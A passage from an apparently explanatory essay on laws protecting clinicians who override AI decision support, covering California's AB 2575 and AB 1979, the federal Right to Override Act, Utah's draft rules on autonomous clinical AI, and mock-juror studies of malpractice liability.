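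The claim about unsupervised overrides seems exaggerated. Under the June text, an employer could not punish a worker "based solely on" overriding the AI or relying on it, and the worker still had to meet the standard of care. Legislators added these limits after a committee of the California Board of Behavioral Sciences (2026), which licenses therapists, discussed whether the original wording would shield employees from professional accountability.

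The limits would have been hard to apply, though. Suppose a nurse dismisses an AI warning about sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The patient gets worse, and the hospital suspends her. The hospital says it did so because of poor care, but she says it was because she overrode the AI. Since both are describing the same act, someone has to decide whether a competent nurse could have dismissed the warning.

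AB 2575 could have left that to the Labor Commissioner. In his veto message, Newsom objected that the office lacked the expertise to decide questions about clinical standards, according to Azra Bihorac's essay *California kept clinical judgment in the law* (Nonalgorithmic, 2026). The message did not mention the provision on lawsuits, so his view of it is unknown.

His objection has some merit. The physicians who reviewed cases for the HyperCritic and Penda studies often disagreed about what counted as an error, and a labor official would have less basis for judging. But his objection is to who decides, so a revised bill could send the clinical question to a panel of peers, like the one that judged recorded exceptions at Northwestern, and leave the employment question to the Commissioner.

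Before the bill reached him, it failed a Senate vote on August 28, with 18 senators for it, 10 against and 12 not voting, according to LegiScan's *CA AB2575* (2026). It needed 21 votes, a majority of all 40 senators. It passed three days later.

### The law he signed

AB 1979, by Assemblymember Mia Bonta, requires health facilities, clinics and medical practices to take "reasonable steps" to ensure that licensed professionals can still use independent judgment when decision support informs a patient's care. It also bars these organizations from using AI to perform, on its own, a clinical function that legally requires a license. According to CalMatters' *AB 1979* (2026), an earlier version would have required organizations to ensure that no clinical decision, as the bill defined it, rested solely on decision support output. The final law drops that requirement.

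The governor's office announced AB 1979 under the heading "Empowering doctors to make the final call", but the bill's digest contains nothing like AB 2575's ban on retaliation. A hospital could therefore let doctors dismiss every AI warning while giving poor reviews to those who dismiss the most. A court might decide that such pressure takes away doctors' ability to judge independently, but the law does not settle the question.

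It is also unclear what "reasonable steps" requires when AI blocks an order. Suppose a hospital used AI to run a hard stop like the one in Philadelphia, where most doctors with a good reason to override it had to call the pharmacy. Allowing overrides by phone probably preserves independent judgment if someone answers within minutes. That is less clear if a patient waits three days for an antibiotic, as one did in the trial. The Medical Board of California and its osteopathic counterpart can act against physicians who break the rules, and their decisions may eventually clarify such cases.

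AB 1979 exempts software for documentation and communication that does not involve professional judgment. This makes sense for an automatic message that a test result is ready, but it is less clear whether the exemption should cover an AI scribe. In the sertraline example, the scribe only drafted a note, but it undid the doctor's plan by leaving out the unusual dose. If the exemption covers scribes, the law would not protect deliberate deviations from such omissions, which are one of the less visible ways to lose them.

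### The Right to Override Act

A federal bill, the *Right to Override Act* (S. 2997), goes further than either California measure. Senators Ed Markey and Richard Blumenthal introduced it in October 2025, and the Senate referred it to its health committee. It will lapse unless it passes before the current Congress ends in early January 2027.

The bill defines an override as a decision contrary to the software's output. Employers would need a policy that lets professionals override "in a timely manner", a requirement relevant to hard stops that take hours or days to release. They would also have to train staff to override the software and set up a committee with at least as many non-managers as managers to review its use.

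The two proposals for protecting clinicians differ in several ways. The California column follows the June text.

| | AB 2575 | Right to Override Act |
|---|---|---|
| Software covered | Machine learning, statistical models, data analytics and other AI | Models trained on data, and algorithms based on guidelines |
| Overrides protected | Those within the worker's scope of practice, with the standard of care still binding | Those the professional judges appropriate for the patient or necessary under the law |
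| Retaliation for following the software | Banned | Not mentioned in the ban on punishing overrides |
| Data on who overrides | No special limits | Employers may not share data on identifiable professionals |
| Who handles complaints of retaliation | State Labor Commissioner | US Department of Labor |

The federal definition clearly covers a simple rule that warns when a heart patient is not on a statin, because such a rule comes from a guideline. It is debatable whether the California definition did. A clinician who overrides that rule needs the same protection as one who overrides a language model, so the federal wording suits deliberate deviations better.

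The federal bill also avoids much of the problem Newsom raised, because an investigator would mainly have to establish that the professional judged the override appropriate at the time, not that the judgment was correct. But the bill would therefore protect mistaken overrides too. The swimmer's doctor sincerely thought stopping her statin was appropriate. If software had recommended continuing it, an employer that disciplined the doctor for overriding that advice could face a penalty of up to $76,987. AB 2575 protected fewer mistaken overrides, but someone had to decide which ones were mistaken. No wording can avoid both problems, since the same deviation may be justified or mistaken depending on the patient.

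### Who may see the overrides

The limit on sharing data could protect clinicians from rankings like Penda's. Under the bill, override data includes any record, such as an audit log, of whether a professional followed the software's output. An employer could not share such data about a named professional, or about a group small enough for others to guess who is in it. The employer could still review how well the software performs.

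The bill would make some of the most useful research on overrides harder. In Boston, a small group of prescribers accounted for many of the overridden kidney alerts, and reviewers disagreed with most of the overrides they sampled. A hospital that wanted to train that group would first have to identify its members. Persell's team sent feedback to individual doctors whose reasons for overriding looked wrong. The bill does not define "sharing", so it is unclear whether a quality team could review one doctor's overrides and discuss them only with that doctor. An explicit exception for confidential feedback would permit this without allowing managers to rank clinicians.

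The bill makes exceptions for telling a patient about a decision and for legal cases, including malpractice suits. So an employer might not be allowed to share a doctor's override history with a department head but still have to give it to a patient's lawyer. The limit would do little to reassure doctors who worry more about lawsuits than about their managers.

### When software acts first

These bills mostly assume that software advises and a clinician decides. Newer systems can prepare an order or carry it out, which changes what a clinician has to do to deviate. On November 24, 2026, Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy posted a draft law that sorts systems into three classes by how much they do before a clinician decides. Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI* (2026) describes the classes, and the example of the frail woman's statin shows how they differ.

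| Class | What the software does | What could happen to the statin |
|---|---|---|
| Assistive | Drafts or suggests, and takes no clinical action until a licensed provider decides | It drafts a renewal, and her doctor declines to sign |
| Directive | Acts under an approved written protocol before a provider reviews the action | It renews the drug, and her doctor has to notice and reverse the order |
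| Integrated autonomous | Diagnoses, treats or prescribes without meaningful review | It renews the drug, and no clinician may look at the order |

With an assistive system, a doctor can stop a drug that a guideline recommends by leaving the system's draft unsigned. A directive system makes the guideline's treatment the default, so the doctor has to act again to keep that decision. An autonomous system could reverse the decision without giving the doctor a chance to object. The right to override protects the doctor's decision less as the system becomes more autonomous, even if the law describes the right in the same words.

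The Utah draft therefore defines meaningful review. A licensed provider has to evaluate the specific output for the specific patient before it reaches them, with the authority to change or reject it. Five practices do not count:

- checking only a sample of outputs;
- reviewing outputs only once patients have received them;
- verifying merely that the software worked or that someone filled in every field of a form;
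- letting an output take effect by default if no clinician intervenes;
- giving the reviewer too many outputs, too little time or too little information.

The last item would be the most demanding in practice. A signature alone cannot show whether the doctor read the draft, which is also a problem with AI-drafted notes that doctors leave unedited. To enforce the rule, Utah would probably need evidence such as how many outputs each clinician reviews per hour and how often reviewers catch errors planted as a test.

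Utah's draft would allow directive and autonomous systems to operate only under a temporary agreement with the state, with regular audits. The company Doctronic already has such an agreement for a pilot that renews prescriptions. Hospitals also could not make using an AI tool a condition of employment. The office calls the draft "not set in stone" and intends it for the 2027 legislative session, so much of this may change.

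### What a guideline proves in court

A doctor whose employer accepts an override may still worry about a lawsuit. In an American malpractice case, the patient generally must show that the doctor fell below the standard of care and that this caused an injury. Either side can use a guideline as evidence of the standard, usually with the help of an expert witness. Departing from the guideline does not by itself prove negligence, and a doctor who followed it can still be found liable.

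When software prompts a doctor to record a reason for departing from a guideline, that reason can greatly help or hurt the doctor in a lawsuit. If the frail woman had a heart attack and her family sued, her doctor could point to the guideline's exception for short life expectancy and to a note that she wanted fewer pills. In a suit over the swimmer's care, the note could be evidence against the doctor, because it gives "cholesterol at target" as the reason, which the guideline contradicts.

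Jurors can compare a doctor's decision with the AI's advice as well as with standard care. Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021), in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, gave 2,000 American adults one of four versions of a case in which an AI system recommended standard or nonstandard care, a physician accepted or rejected the recommendation, and the treatment harmed the patient. When the AI recommended standard care, participants were less inclined to hold the physician liable for accepting the advice than for rejecting it. When it recommended nonstandard care, rejecting the advice and giving standard care did not similarly protect the physician.

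The first result is more worrying for deliberate deviations, because software that draws on the guideline will usually recommend standard care, so a doctor who deviates goes against both the guideline and the software. But participants read about a single harmful outcome, and the experiment did not test whether a good reason for the deviation would have changed their minds.

### Jurors and the missed brain bleed

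Later experiments led to Bettelheim's November 2026 report, *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy*. Michael Bernstein of Brown University and colleagues asked mock jurors about radiologists who had missed something on a scan. In one case, 652 adults read about a missed brain bleed that left the patient with permanent damage. Nonalgorithmic gives the results for three versions of the case.

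| What jurors learned about the AI | Sided with the patient |
|---|---|
| The radiologist did not use AI | 56.3% |
| The AI had flagged the bleed | 72.9% |
| The AI had flagged the bleed, but half of its flags are false alarms | 48.8% |

In a second case, about a fatal lung cancer, 78.7 percent sided with the patient when the AI had flagged the cancer and the radiologist had not. The study came out in May 2025, before the news report.

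Telling jurors about false alarms lowered support for the patient by 24 points, to slightly below the level without AI. A hospital that measures how often its software raises needless challenges could therefore help a doctor defend an override. The hospital would also have a reason to reduce those challenges, but the 48.8 percent figure suggests that jurors do not expect doctors to obey a tool they know is unreliable.

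Whether a doctor reviews the case before seeing the AI's output may matter too. In another of the group's studies, about 75 percent of participants sided against a radiologist who read the scan only once, after seeing the AI's flag, compared with 53 percent when the radiologist had also read it beforehand. Doctors who record their own plan before they see a warning might get a similar benefit, though the study did not test treatment decisions. Bettelheim notes that it is uncertain whether doctors can find time for a second look.

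These experiments are an imperfect guide to deliberate deviations. The radiologists overlooked something, whereas a doctor who stops a statin on purpose has weighed the drug's benefits. Real juries also hear expert testimony and discuss the case, and many disputes settle before trial. The percentages apply only to cases in which a patient has already been harmed and sued, so they do not show how likely a doctor is to be sued after overriding AI.

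### The safest choice for the doctor

Even a small legal risk can distort decisions if it falls on only one choice. Suppose AI flags 100 scans that a radiologist considers normal, and one of them shows a bleed. If the radiologist orders further tests for all 100 patients, 99 have an unnecessary test, but few are likely to sue. If the radiologist overrides all 100 flags, one patient's bleed is missed, and that patient has a strong reason to sue. Testing everyone is legally safer, whether or not it is better for the patients as a group. Bernstein warns of this kind of defensive medicine, which adds costs and makes patients anxious.

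In November 2026 the American Medical Association called for federal and state laws to protect physicians from liability when AI products injure patients, according to *Docs' AI angst* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026). The association also wants AI companies to carry adequate liability insurance and disclose their products' limitations. Such liability protection would be fair to a doctor who followed advice that seemed sound but turned out to be wrong. However, a doctor who rejected correct advice could hardly blame the product, so these laws could add to the legal incentive to follow the software.

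The Utah draft has the same imbalance. Under the draft, neither using AI nor declining to use it breaches the standard of care by itself. But the draft presumes that a clinician who acted on a wrong output met the standard if nothing the system showed could reasonably have revealed the error. The patient's lawyer can rebut this presumption by showing that a reasonable provider would have noticed the error. The presumption does not protect the hospital or the developer. Nonalgorithmic describes no matching presumption for a clinician who had a sound reason to go against the output.

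Legislators could add legal protection for clinicians who record a specific reason when they override the AI. Overriding it would then be about as safe to defend as following it, and doctors would have a better motive for writing notes that colleagues can use. But the protection would also reward them for typing any plausible reason, and British practices showed that rewards can affect which exceptions doctors record. The patient's lawyer would therefore need the same chance to challenge the recorded reason as to challenge a clinician's reliance on a faulty output.
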